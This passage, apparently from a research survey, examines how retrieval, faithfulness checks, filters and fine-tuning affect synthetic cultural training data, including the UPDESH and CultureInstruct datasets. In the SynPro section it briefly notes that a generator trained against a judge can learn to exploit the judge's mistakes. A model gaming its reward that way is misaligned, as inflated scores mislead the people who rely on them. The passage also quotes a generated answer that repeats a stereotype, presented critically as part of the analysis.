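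Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, offer a different explanation. They suspect that retrieval leads a model to summarise information without first checking whether it should answer at all. They gave five small models access to Wikipedia or the web, and an LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, with low scores for stereotyped ones. Every model scored lower with retrieval on both bias tests. GPT-4o-mini, for example, fell from 4.28 to 3.54 with Wikipedia and to 3.37 or 3.13 with the web, depending on the software. In a test on a small Llama model, a single document caused most of the drop, and ten documents added little. Making the retrieved pages more relevant didn't restore the original score.

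The two explanations are compatible because the scores measure different things. A model that never answers "unknown" but guesses evenly in both directions would get a bias score of zero on Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala's measure and fail every question in the Google test. Retrieval may make a model more likely to give a definite answer, while the content of the retrieved text determines which answer it gives. If so, removing stereotyped pages would solve only part of the problem, because the generator would still write with too much confidence.

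### Knowing facts and writing like a local

Multiple-choice tests can't show whether retrieval improves longer writing, so Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also had Gemini write stories. They turned ten of the questions into prompts, such as one for a story about people eating fruit, and set each in ten countries. Gemini wrote the stories without retrieval, with the knowledge base and with search. Nine people from each of the ten cultures then rated how culturally informed each story was, from 0 to 4, without knowing which method had produced it.

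The method made no significant difference (p = .827) and showed no sign of helping some countries more than others. With 90 raters and 30 stories each, the study had a 99.8% chance of detecting even a fairly small effect, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain the result. However, Gemini with search sometimes summarised the subject when the prompt called for a story, and raters marked these responses down. Those lower ratings could mask an improvement in cultural content.

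The team therefore distinguished two kinds of cultural awareness, knowledge of facts about a culture and fluency, which is the ability to write like someone who has lived in it. Search improved factual knowledge, but neither kind of retrieval measurably improved fluency.

Of three sample stories about a shared meal in Mexico, the version written with search mentions *pan dulce*, *enchiladas verdes* and *pozole*, while the version written from memory has fewer dishes. The plots and characters hardly differ. All three stories have a warm family gathering at sunset, a Miguel and a teenage girl called Sofia. A dataset of such stories could be full of correct details and still have very little diversity.

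### Newer models and harder questions

Tests from 2026 confirm that search improves cultural knowledge, but usually only modestly. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,610 practical questions set in 51 countries and regions. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 37.9% to 44.5%. Most of the benefit came on the hardest questions, where accuracy rose from 10.1% to 18.5%. On *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026), which asks about long videos, search raised GPT-5's score only from 42.2 to 44.8, mainly because the hard part is recognising what is on the screen.

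Search helps less evenly with obscure local facts. For *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 1,064 questions from local sources in 11 languages. Web search added four to five points for GPT-5.2 and nothing for DeepSeek-V3.2, which stayed at 18.5%. They blame poorly indexed local websites and models' failure to use what the search does find. They found English pages that directly answered only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, so a pipeline that searches in English would miss nearly all of this material.

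Retrieval can even lower accuracy. *CORAL* (2026) tested a small Qwen3 model on BLEnD in 13 languages, with and without retrieved documents. The simplest retrieval method lowered accuracy in ten languages, including English, where it fell from 82.4% to 77.7%. A more selective method, in which a larger model directs the search, did better than no retrieval in eight languages.

These newer tests measure knowledge, not stereotyping, so we don't know whether a current model with web search would still do so badly on the fighter question. Bhutani and colleagues' results suggest that a test of this should include other languages as well as English, the only language in the Google test. GPT-4 Turbo gave the stereotyped answer to 33.6% of their questions in English and 43.0% in the original languages.

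### Whose pages the search returns

A search engine also determines whose descriptions of a country appear in its results. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) sent questions about 1,901 news events from nine Latin American countries to three search engines and four language models with web search. They varied the language of each question and the user's apparent location.

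When users searched from within a country in its main language, only 41.3% of the news sources from the search engines were domestic. The domestic share was lower for the language models, with gaps ranging from 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to 11.6 for Perplexity's Sonar. Countries with more registered websites generally had a larger domestic share, and only Brazil and Argentina averaged above 50% in every system.

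Kerche and colleagues also measured how often the same outlets came up for different questions. When the questions were in English, all four models drew on a narrower range of outlets within each country than the search engines did. Developers who write English queries may likewise get many examples that depend on the same few outlets.

The study covers news, and pages about weddings or manners could come from a different mix of sources. It also used older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. A foreign page isn't necessarily worse than a domestic one, since a newspaper in the capital can misrepresent a mountain village as easily as a foreign travel writer can. But outsiders tend to write about what seems different to them, so a dataset based mostly on their pages will probably overstate how unusual a country is.

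### From answers to training data

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested the answers a model gives when it has retrieved text in its context. They didn't train a model on those answers, so applying their findings to synthetic data is an inference.

The inference is plausible for a system like CultureManager, whose search agent also gives Google results to a generator. A true/false format could make the stereotyping worse, because Gemini could at least answer that it was unsure. But a developer can choose better queries, ask for neutral summaries and discard bad examples before training, none of which the Google team tried. Writing a sample hateful post is also a very different task from guessing a stranger's nationality.

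A direct test would compare a student trained on examples written with web search against one trained on examples written from memory, which the CultureManager ablation study did not do. Both students would answer BLEnD and the stereotype test without retrieval.

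## Whether generated text stays true to its source: three experiments

Comparing students trained with and without web search would show whether the pages help, but it would not show whether the training examples match the pages. To measure that, researchers split a generated text into separate claims, check each one against the source, and report the share that the source supports:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

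*Attributable by Construction* (2026) recounts that older measures of faithfulness counted the words a text shared with its source, while later ones tested whether the source implied the text. Shared words are a poor guide because "Ostranian brides are obedient" and "Ostranian brides are not obedient" differ by only one word.

Language models now usually both split a text into claims and check them. In *MaxIM* (2026), a small Gemini model rewrites a text as single-fact sentences, replacing pronouns with names so that each sentence makes sense alone. GPT-4.1 then checks the sentences against the source. The benchmark in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) scores each claim separately on whether it came from the source and whether it is correct.

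The sentence "In Ostrania, the groom's family pays for the wedding and gives the bride's mother a silver bracelet" contains three claims: the family pays, it gives the mother a bracelet, and the bracelet is silver. The travel article supports neither claim about the bracelet, and it supports the first only "in some regions". A lenient checker would ignore the loss of that qualifier and score the sentence 1/3, while a strict one would score it 0. For anyone worried about stereotypes, the lost qualifier is the most important fault to detect.

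Checkers also make mistakes. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested several on about 3,000 claims that people had labelled. MiniCheck, a small model built for this job, agreed with the human labels 83.1% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 84.3% of the time. If a checker is right 83% of the time on supported and unsupported claims alike, a text with 95% of its claims supported will score 0.95 × 0.83 + 0.05 × 0.17, or about 80%. Comparing two generators with the same checker is therefore safer than treating either score as the true share of supported claims.

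### How errors accumulate

Suppose a summarising step keeps 95% of claims correct, and so does the writing step that follows. If the errors are independent, about 90% of the claims in the final text are correct (0.95 × 0.95). Five such steps would leave about 77%. The errors may not be independent, since a confusing sentence could cause mistakes in both steps. The loss would then be smaller. The calculation also assumes that the second step never corrects a mistake made in the first.

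It is fairly safe to assume that generated text stays true to its source. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had models pass on a work briefing containing twelve invented facts through six rewrites, with each model seeing only the previous version. With a strong model, at least 97% of the facts survived, whatever the format. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), between 61% and 82% survived. Zeng also swapped in a wrong name halfway through the weak model's chains of rewrites, and it lasted to the end in 83% to 100% of them, depending on the format. The strong model's result is encouraging, but it was told to pass on everything, whereas a summariser has to leave things out.

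*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* tests a real data pipeline in which a checker removed every unsupported claim and a model then merged the remaining claims into paragraphs. If splitting and merging were perfect, every claim would have passed a second check, but only 94.4% passed in text originally written by Mistral and 92.7% in text by Llama 2. The team read 20 of the faulty texts and found that merging had added invented content to five.

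One remedy is to give later steps the original input. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) found that pipelines lose up to 40 points of accuracy when each stage receives only the previous stage's output, and describes adding the original problem back to a later stage's input. In a system like CultureManager, the generator would receive the web page along with the summary. Its input would be longer, but it could recover the phrase "in some regions".

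### Rewarding a generator for faithfulness

A developer can also train the generator to stay close to its source. Yu and Xiong (2026) did this in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* with SynPro, a system that turns English web pages into extra pretraining data. Its generator either rephrases a page or "reformats" it, for example as questions and answers.

They used reinforcement learning, in which the generator writes several versions of a text, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring versions more likely. The score was

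reward = quality + faithfulness + 3 × influence

A small model rates quality, which includes coherence and focus. Influence is an estimate of how much the student still has to learn from the text. Faithfulness is either 1 or 0. For reformatted pages, a second small model, which Yu and Xiong trained on 10,000 labels from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gives a 1 if the questions are about the original page's subject and that page supports the answers. Rephrased text scores 1 if its meaning is close to the original, its structure is the same, and it is no more than 1.25 times as long, which leaves little room for invented material.

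They then tested three versions of the generator on 1,000 pages that it had not seen during this training.

| Generator | Reformatted examples judged faithful | Average similarity of rephrased pages to the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 0.68 |
| Trained without the faithfulness reward | 55.0% | 0.52 |
| Trained with the faithfulness reward | 96.1% | 0.75 |

Training for quality alone made the questions and answers more faithful but made the rephrased pages less faithful. Good writing is therefore not a reliable sign of faithfulness, and developers who want faithful text have to reward faithfulness directly.

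The starting figure of 34.8% comes from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters. It had already been trained to follow instructions, so such training does not guarantee faithfulness. But the figure is weak evidence about GPT-4o, which is far larger and would very probably have started much higher.

The 96.1% figure may be too high, because the same judge supplied the training reward and scored the final test, and a generator trained against a judge can learn to exploit its mistakes. As an independent check, Yu and Xiong compared the names of people, places and other entities in the reformatted texts with those in the originals. After training with the faithfulness reward, 76% of texts scored above 80% on this measure, up from 62% before training. This improvement is much smaller than the one in the judge's scores.

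Generated text can also repeat the right names but reverse the source's meaning. One source passage says that many Americans treasured the militia system because it tended to "deprive the government of an excuse for maintaining standing armies". From this, an early version of the generator, already trained for faithfulness, wrote a question about which system people had criticised for doing so. The answer, "The militia system", names the right system, but the question turns praise into criticism. The same error could occur with a page about a wedding custom.

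The faithfulness reward also helped the student model. A student with 400 million parameters averaged 50.3% on nine tests when its generator was trained with all three rewards, 48.5% without the faithfulness reward, and 46.8% when the student trained on repeats of the original pages. Faithful rephrasing also preserved more of the original variety. Yu and Xiong sorted texts into eight groups by meaning, and 99.2% of the rephrased pages stayed in the same group as their originals, compared with 42.2% before the generator was trained, when it tended to turn pages into generic advice.

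### Checking each example against its own source

Developers who use a commercial model often can't retrain it this way, but they can filter what it writes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three Qwen models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each generate about 8,000 question-and-answer pairs from commercial contracts, biomedical abstracts and English Wikipedia. They recorded the exact passage each pair was written from.

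Without such a record, a checker has to search for evidence and may find the wrong page. In the Ostrania example, a search for silver bracelets might return another article that mentions them. The checker would approve the claim even though the generator had made it up, so this kind of search is closer to a test of accuracy than of faithfulness.

The team compared the two methods on 3,507 dialogue replies that already had faithfulness labels. Having the exact source passage helped the largest judge a little, giving an F1 of 0.614 compared with 0.590 for a retrieved passage. The smallest judge did slightly better with the retrieved passage.

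Even the better filter passed only 64% of the faithful replies, and 41% of the replies it passed were unfaithful. This was a hard test, since the published scores imply that at least 70% of the replies were unfaithful. If the filter made errors at the same rates on a dataset with 10% unfaithful examples, it would reduce that share to about 3% or less, but it would also discard more than a third of the faithful examples.

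#### Why a quality filter isn't enough

The second filter rated helpfulness and general quality without access to the source, so it can't detect the invented bracelet in a sentence that reads well. The faithfulness filter will pass a dull or badly worded question as long as the source supports the answer. For the 8-billion-parameter generator and the smaller judge, 13.4% of examples failed only the faithfulness filter, 16.9% failed only the quality filter, and 11.8% failed both.

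The separation was less clear with the larger judge. Its quality filter rejected more than half of each dataset, including roughly 70% of the examples that failed the faithfulness filter. So a strict quality filter removes many unfaithful examples, but mainly because it removes so many examples of every kind. It passed only 14% of the faithful dialogue replies.

The planted faults that were hardest to catch were details a generator had added from its own memory, like the bracelet. Together, the two filters caught only about half of these in data from the 4-billion-parameter generator, but more than 80% of contradictions in data from the two larger generators.

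#### Repairing rejected examples

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tried to repair rejected examples. If an example had very little support in its source passage, the generator first rewrote it under stricter instructions to use only that passage. If the example was closer to passing, the generator rewrote it at different temperatures (levels of randomness). As a last resort, it wrote a new question. Examples that failed on quality got one rewrite aimed at the weakness the judge had identified.

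With the largest generator, 88.5% of examples eventually passed the filter with repair, compared with 72.2% when the generator just tried again up to five times. But a higher pass rate doesn't prove that the repaired examples are faithful, since each new attempt gives the filter another chance to pass an unfaithful text by mistake. If a filter wrongly passes one in five unfaithful texts, and its mistakes are independent, it will pass at least one of four unfaithful attempts 59% of the time.

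#### What the student gained

The team fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter student model on each dataset and measured how closely its answers matched the wording of reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without filtering, the score rose from 0.523 with the smallest generator to 0.573 with the largest. Applying both filters added 0.016 for the smallest generator and only 0.003 for the other two. Filtering can remove bad answers but can't improve the rest, and the larger generators wrote better answers to begin with.

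Filtering for faithfulness may still be necessary with a larger generator. The main score measures how closely a student's wording matches a reference answer, so a student can score well while getting one important detail wrong. On the study's own measure of faithfulness, which compares the student's answers with the source passage, students of the largest generator scored slightly lower than students of the smallest (0.854 against 0.861, with both filters).

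### Why the most accurate text may not produce the most truthful student

So far the aim has been to make the training text match its source. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* tested whether accurate text also makes the student truthful. The team fine-tuned three models of about seven billion parameters each to write biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. Some versions learned from human-written Wikipedia text, and others from text the model wrote itself.

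The self-written text contained errors, so the team split it into claims and filtered them in two ways. The first filter kept claims that Wikipedia supported. The second used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The team describes the probe as measuring what the model believes, but its training labels also came from Wikipedia, for a separate set of people.

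The table below gives the results for biographies of people outside the training data. The last three columns give the percentage of claims in the students' answers that Wikipedia supported.

| Training text | Supported claims in the training text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia | 100% by definition | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
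| Own text, filtered using Wikipedia | 100% by definition | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| Own text, filtered using the probe | 79–86% | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

The models trained on the least accurate text were the most truthful. Removing true statements could also help. When the team used the probe to filter out claims in the Wikipedia text that Mistral didn't seem to treat as true, Mistral's score rose from 54.9 to 66.9.

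The likely reason is that Wikipedia contains many facts the student hasn't learned. Suppose a training example names the university where an obscure geologist taught, and the student has never encountered him. The student may learn that fact, but the example also trains it to name a university when it hasn't learned the right one. Text that matches what the student has already learned trains it to report that knowledge. This explanation fits the finding that filtering with the probe generally helped most with people and topics that rarely appear in web text.

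Fine-tuning made Mistral's biographies more accurate but less informative. Before fine-tuning, Mistral made about 63 claims per biography, roughly 19 of them right and 44 wrong. Afterwards, the best version made about ten, eight of them right, and declined to answer 29% of the time. The comparison may also be unfair, because the models trained on Wikipedia for ten times as many steps, which gave them more time to learn unfamiliar facts.

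#### How new facts damage old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied a related problem, in which a model starts getting questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it couldn't, mostly about places and artworks. Its accuracy on other facts that it had recalled reliably before fine-tuning rose to 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When they left the new facts out of the training data, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

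To find the cause, they invented two kinds of place names. Some resembled real city names, such as "Bergadena", a mixture of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After the model learned a million facts about the city-like names, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With a million random codes, it fell by no more than four points. A simple shortage of storage space doesn't explain this difference, because it would have caused similar damage in both cases.

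Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory in which each name has an internal representation. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for similar names, such as Milan, towards Greece. In simplified form,

chance of forgetting a fact = g(m / (η√(S/d))), where S = M × average squared overlap

Here g is a decreasing function, and m is the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival. M is the number of new facts, η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), and d is the number of dimensions in the representations. Doubling the overlap between new and old names has the same effect on S as learning four times as many facts.

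This theory explains why a model loses old knowledge, but the Wikipedia experiment mostly concerned false claims about people the student model may never have known about. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts could well cause both problems.

### When the student knows little about a culture

None of these experiments tested cultural content or measured stereotypes. Unlike wedding customs, the topics they covered (contracts, biographies, film plots and the locations of cities) have right answers that seldom vary within a country. Applying the findings to cultural data is therefore an inference, but there are good reasons to expect similar problems.

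Models know some cultures much less well than others. *From Facts to Folklore* (2025) found that models were more accurate on popular Bengali terms than on obscure ones. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models lack knowledge of a rare topic, they often produce fluent falsehoods instead of expressing uncertainty. A training set about a little-known culture would consist largely of facts new to the student model, even if every example were faithful and accurate.

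A dataset devoted to one culture may be especially risky. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented people's birth years, universities and other details. Hallucination was worst when every fact of a given type was new, and even a small number of such facts increased it considerably. CultureManager trains a separate adapter for each culture, so for a little-known culture, nearly all the training facts of a given type could be new to the model. Using LoRA would not prevent the problem. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, the best LoRA version ended with 83% accuracy on the old facts, only five points better than ordinary fine-tuning.

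Models also lose partial knowledge most easily. Kaplan and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about 21 points on facts the model knew only inconsistently, which have a small m in their formula, compared with 13 points on facts it knew well. Similar names add to the risk. *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (2026) reports that models sometimes confuse French and Haitian Creole place names, so teaching a student many new Haitian names might disturb what it knows about French ones, and vice versa.

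Training only on claims the student already treats as true would avoid some of this, but it can't teach the student about a new culture. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* warns that a model might learn to decline requests about people of some genders or races more often than others. The same could happen with countries. A claim the student treats as true may also be an unfair stereotype that appeared thousands of times in its training data. The probe tended to keep shorter, vaguer claims, so it might keep "Ostranians are hospitable" and discard a precise statement about two mountain villages. Restricting training to well-known facts can also suppress weaker knowledge. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, it cut accuracy on barely known facts from about 16% to 5%.

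*Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) takes the opposite approach and deliberately favours rare entities, many without a Wikipedia article. This improves balance, but it also trains the model on the facts most likely to be unfamiliar to it.

Developers can include these facts and still limit the damage. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss from 15 points to two with self-distillation, which penalises the student for moving too far from the answers of an earlier copy of itself. The student still learned nearly all the new facts. Dang and colleagues added familiar facts at the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. Mixing them in throughout training worked less well.

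Either way, a developer should first test what the student knows, because a country's wealth or region doesn't reliably predict how much a model knows about it. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that models often knew more about China, India and Japan than about Germany or Spain. Kaplan and colleagues asked a model each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and recorded how often it answered correctly. A developer could use the same test to find out which cultural facts the student knows, half knows or doesn't know.

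## UPDESH and CultureInstruct: large instruction sets built from web text

*The Role of Synthetic Data in Multilingual, Multi-Cultural AI Systems* (2025) describes how Chitale, Gumma and colleagues built UPDESH, a Microsoft dataset of 9.5 million training examples in 13 Indian languages and English. Developers can check only a tiny sample of a dataset this large claim by claim. For the rest, they rely on automatic filters and on how well the student model performs after training.

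### Translated puzzles and Wikipedia pages

Chitale and colleagues assume that reasoning depends little on language or culture, so they had Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct translate English examples written by other models for maths, logic puzzles and similar tasks. They expected translation to work badly for cultural knowledge and natural prose, so they had Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B write new examples from Wikipedia pages in each language. These new examples included questions that combine facts from different parts of a page, summaries, conversations between invented characters, and stories. The stories, like CultureManager's invented posts, can't be faithful in the usual sense.

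To find cultural material, the team used Wikipedia's category tree, in which editors file articles under topics and subtopics. A program started from "Culture of India" and the matching categories for each state and territory, and followed the subcategories two or three levels down. It found about 56,000 entries on subjects such as festivals, food, architecture and religious practice, and the team sampled 26,800 of them. The generator therefore doesn't choose the topics, but the program finds only what somebody has written up and filed under culture. It might miss what office workers in Pune eat for lunch, for example. The starting categories have English names and each language has the same number of cultural questions, so student models in all the languages are probably learning from the same articles, whatever the Wikipedias in those languages cover.

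These articles account for only about 4% of UPDESH. Each language has about 525,000 translated examples, or 77% of the total, and 158,000 from the Wikipedia part, of which 26,800 use the cultural articles. Maths problems alone make up 29% of the dataset. Some of the other Wikipedia pages will also cover Indian subjects, but nobody selected them for that reason.

### What the filters catch

UPDESH's language filter kept a text only if an identification program was at least 75% confident that it was in the right language. This filter and the one for repeated words together removed less than 2% of most kinds of example and about 0.35% of the cultural questions. They removed 17% of the translations into Indian languages. The rate was highest for Assamese because the model often wrote in Bengali, which uses almost the same script.

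The low drop rates show that the generator usually wrote in the right language and didn't get stuck repeating itself. Chitale and colleagues treat them as a sign of high quality, but neither filter compares a text with its source.

For the translated part, a smaller Llama model turned samples back into English, which were compared with the originals using ChrF, a 0 to 100 measure of how many short sequences of letters two texts share. Scores ranged from 43 for reading comprehension in Odia to 97 for worked examples in Assamese. Back-translation reveals lost content well but often misses clumsy wording, because a stilted word-for-word translation can return to English almost intact.

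### When nearly everything passes

Fifteen native speakers then rated 2,000 items from the Wikipedia part, in Assamese, Gujarati, Hindi, Malayalam and Punjabi. They scored each item from 0 to 2 on several qualities, including whether an answer kept to its source and whether it contained harmful stereotypes. Of 10,000 ratings, almost all were 2 and only 27 (0.27%) were 0.

This is good evidence that total failures are rare in those five languages. But because nearly every score is the maximum, we can't tell from the ratings which languages have weaker data, whether a change to the pipeline improved the data, or whether the data is excellent or the raters were lenient.

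The raters flagged one item in a set of 500 for problematic content. At that rate, the roughly 2.2 million examples in the Wikipedia part would include about 4,400 such items. Because this estimate rests on a single flagged item, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1%, or about 24,000 items. The raters also judged items one at a time, so they could not tell whether the same few festivals kept recurring across the dataset.

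#### Agreement with the LLM judge

GPT-4o scored the same items and agreed with the native speakers 96–98% of the time on toxicity, but only 45–60% on fluency and on whether a character in a conversation stayed consistent. Chitale and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are reliable for clear-cut criteria but weak on cultural and linguistic nuance.

The toxicity figure is less impressive than it looks, because toxic texts were so rare. Suppose people call two of 100 texts toxic, and the judge also calls two toxic, but a different two. They agree on the other 96, so their agreement is 96% even though the judge missed every text that people had flagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

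kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, chance agreement is 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02, or about 0.961, so kappa is about −0.02, close to the zero expected from a judge that rates at random.

The low figures are also hard to interpret. The native speakers gave nearly every item a 2, so GPT-4o must have scored about half the items lower. It may have marked down good Malayalam or noticed faults that the raters let pass. Some of the disagreement could also come from the scale, since the sample judge prompts in the paper ask for a score from 1 to 5. Planting known faults in the text, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did, would show whether the raters or the model judged more accurately.

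CultureSynth shows how much ratings can depend on the rater. Zhang and colleagues had two native speakers per language check 120 question-and-answer pairs. For Arabic, French and Portuguese, one rater judged every question clear, while the other judged only about 85% clear. The ratings for cultural relevance are more informative because they vary between languages and the raters mostly agreed. About 95% of the Spanish questions were rated culturally relevant, but only 67% of the Korean ones were, so roughly a third of the Korean questions could have been about almost any country.

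CultureSynth is mainly a test for models, although its developers offer 15,211 of its 19,360 pairs for fine-tuning or further testing. GPT-4o and a Qwen model agreed 85% of the time when judging other models' answers, and the developers conclude that the results hardly depend on the choice of judge. That may be true of these two, but they could share blind spots about Korea, and the 85% figure does not measure how often either would agree with a Korean reader.

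### What UPDESH did for its students

Chitale and colleagues fine-tuned the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4 on UPDESH and on three older instruction sets. Bactrian-X consists of translated English instructions. The Aya Collection combines translations, templates and human-written examples. IndicAlign combines several sources, including translations and model-written conversations based on Wikipedia articles about India.

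In the table, "understanding" is the average percentage of correct answers on eight multiple-choice tests, and "generation" is the average ChrF score on five writing tests.

| Training data | Llama, understanding | Llama, generation | Phi-4, understanding | Phi-4, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.3 | 8.9 | 53.2 | 34.2 |
| Bactrian-X | 45.4 | 23.8 | 49.3 | 24.5 |
| IndicAlign | 42.1 | 15.7 | 51.7 | 13.8 |
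| Aya Collection | 42.7 | 9.7 | 54.4 | 13.9 |
| UPDESH | 42.9 | 36.4 | 56.6 | 36.6 |

UPDESH did best on generation with both students, but four of the five generation tests are translation tests, and UPDESH includes translation exercises in both directions. Some students trained on competing datasets also failed outright. After training on the Aya Collection, Llama scored 0.5 when translating into English, which is too low for even a bad translation and suggests that it was writing in the wrong language or not translating at all. The students clearly learned to carry out the task from UPDESH, but these scores don't show whether they learned anything about India.

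About 70% of the rise in Phi-4's average score for understanding came from one test, Belebele, in which the student reads a passage and answers a question about it. Phi-4's score on that test rose from 54.6 to 74.4. Much of UPDESH consists of questions about a passage, so Phi-4 may have improved more in reading than in knowledge. Chitale and colleagues note that students do best on tests that resemble their training data.

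They also report that the gains were largest in languages with few digital resources. Phi-4's understanding score rose from 42.2 to 70.3 in Assamese and from 60.4 to 61.8 in Hindi. But the Assamese scores all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 900, the number of questions Belebele has in each language, so they seem to come from that reading test alone.

The results are less favourable on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge. Llama scored 30.6 after training on UPDESH and 39.1 after training on Bactrian-X, which has no local sources. UPDESH raised Phi-4's score slightly, from 45.5 to 47.2, but the Aya Collection raised it to 48.0. On a trivia test in Indian languages, UPDESH lowered Phi-4's score from 68.3 to 60.1. The drop may be the kind of forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues found after training on unfamiliar facts, but UPDESH also has almost no examples with short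 answers, which could have hurt the models trained on it in tests like these.

### Is cultural grounding essential?

In the version of the paper published in July 2026, Chitale and colleagues conclude that effective multilingual AI "requires multi-faceted, culturally grounded data curation strategies". Their most direct evidence is a comparison of student models trained on all of UPDESH, on each of its parts, and on other datasets. The team worked with a non-profit organisation to collect 4,399 questions in 11 Indian languages about health, education, money and law. GPT-4o then made nearly 92,000 pairwise comparisons of the models' answers.

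The team turned the results into Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. After each comparison, a model's rating rises if it did better than expected and falls if it did worse. Only the differences between ratings matter, and a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%.

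The student trained on all of UPDESH had the highest rating, 1696, followed by the IndicAlign student with 1659. By the formula, the UPDESH student should score about 55% against the IndicAlign student. The student trained only on the translated part of UPDESH, which has no cultural grounding, had a rating of 1537, higher than the 1483 of the student trained only on the culturally grounded Wikipedia part. Both were rated far below the student trained on the two parts together.

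The grounded student nevertheless won a larger share of its comparisons than the translated student. Ties could explain this. Suppose one student wins 45 of 100 comparisons, loses 45 and ties 10, while another wins 40, loses 30 and ties 30. If a tie counts as half a win, the first scores 50 points and the second 55, so the second would get the higher rating against the same opponents despite having fewer wins. If the team updated the ratings after each comparison, the order of the comparisons could also have affected them.

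These results don't show how much cultural grounding matters. The two parts of UPDESH differ in task, size and the model that produced them, so the gap between 1483 and 1537 could have several causes. IndicAlign's high rating doesn't answer the question either, because IndicAlign also contains text based on Wikipedia.

The questions may have little to do with culture. A sample question in Malayalam is about whether building muscle requires protein powder or food provides enough protein. One in Punjabi is about how to check whether a person asking for your documents is really a government official. People in India need answers to such questions, but articles about festivals and temples won't help much with them. The judge, GPT-4o, is another weakness because it had agreed with native speakers on fluency only about half the time. A large number of comparisons reduces random error but doesn't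 correct a judge's consistent preference for a certain style.

Even if grounding helps, the student learns about India as Wikipedia describes it. Chitale and colleagues warn that Wikipedia favours well-documented urban practices over rural and oral traditions. In Ostrania, a pipeline based on Wikipedia would therefore be more likely to leave out the mountain villages than the cities.

### CultureInstruct and its specialised generator

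Pham, Li and colleagues (2025) built *CultureInstruct*, a set of 430,000 English examples about 183 countries, from the open web. They started with Dolma, a public collection of 2.5 billion documents, and kept the roughly 12 million that contained several words, such as "tradition", "folklore" and "etiquette", from lists for 11 topics. A small text classifier then kept the 214,000 documents most similar to ten existing cultural datasets.

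This selection favours pages that call something a tradition over pages that describe how people live. Religion and history are the largest topics in CultureInstruct, and social life is the smallest at 4.35%. Pham and colleagues explain that material on social life is hard to find on the public web, but their keywords probably contributed to the shortage. Choosing pages that resemble existing datasets also tends to reproduce the gaps in those datasets.

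The generator, Bonito, is an open model trained to write a question and answer from a document and a type of task, such as summarising. At first it invented details when given cultural pages. From a text on Vietnamese food, it wrote a question about how long pho takes to cook and the answer "A few minutes", although the text has no cooking time. Pham and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write 15,400 examples, using 200 documents from each of the 11 topics and seven types of task, and fine-tuned Bonito on them. The tuned version wrote 1.5 million examples. Removing near-duplicates and thinning out groups of similar examples left about 430,000.

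#### What people checked

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated 87% of the tuned generator's examples "Excellent". Five graduate students then rated 234 examples, and the Llama model matched their majority verdict on 71% of them. It sometimes failed to detect invented content.

One example has a passage about the Caribbean country of Saint Kitts and Nevis and asks what the country is known for. The answer mentions its "significant contributions to the music industry, particularly reggae", but the passage doesn't mention music. Reggae comes from Jamaica, so the generator seems to have relied on an outsider's idea of the Caribbean. The graduate students rated the example "Poor", but the judge rated it "Good" and praised the answer for mentioning music.

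In another example, the entire source is a link title, "Thomas Sankara at the Marxists Internet Archive". From this, Bonito wrote an answer about Sankara's fight against corruption as president of Burkina Faso and his assassination in 1987. The answer is broadly accurate but unfaithful, because Bonito supplied it from memory. The students rated it "Very Poor", while the judge again chose "Good". The judge did better on omissions, and in two cases flagged missing details that the students had overlooked.

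Pham and colleagues also give an example of a mostly faithful answer that passes on a stereotype. The source is a web essay that claims, without citing figures, that most African-American families are poor, lack books at home and have few literate role models. From it, Bonito generated a question about the challenges African-American families face in helping their children learn to read. The answer repeats the essay's claims as facts, though it adds that these problems apply particularly to low-income families. In a related answer, Bonito put "Research shows" before the claim that reading with children is common in richer families. The essay had mentioned evidence only for the benefits of reading, so the added phrase made an unsupported generalisation sound better established.

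#### What the benchmark gains measure

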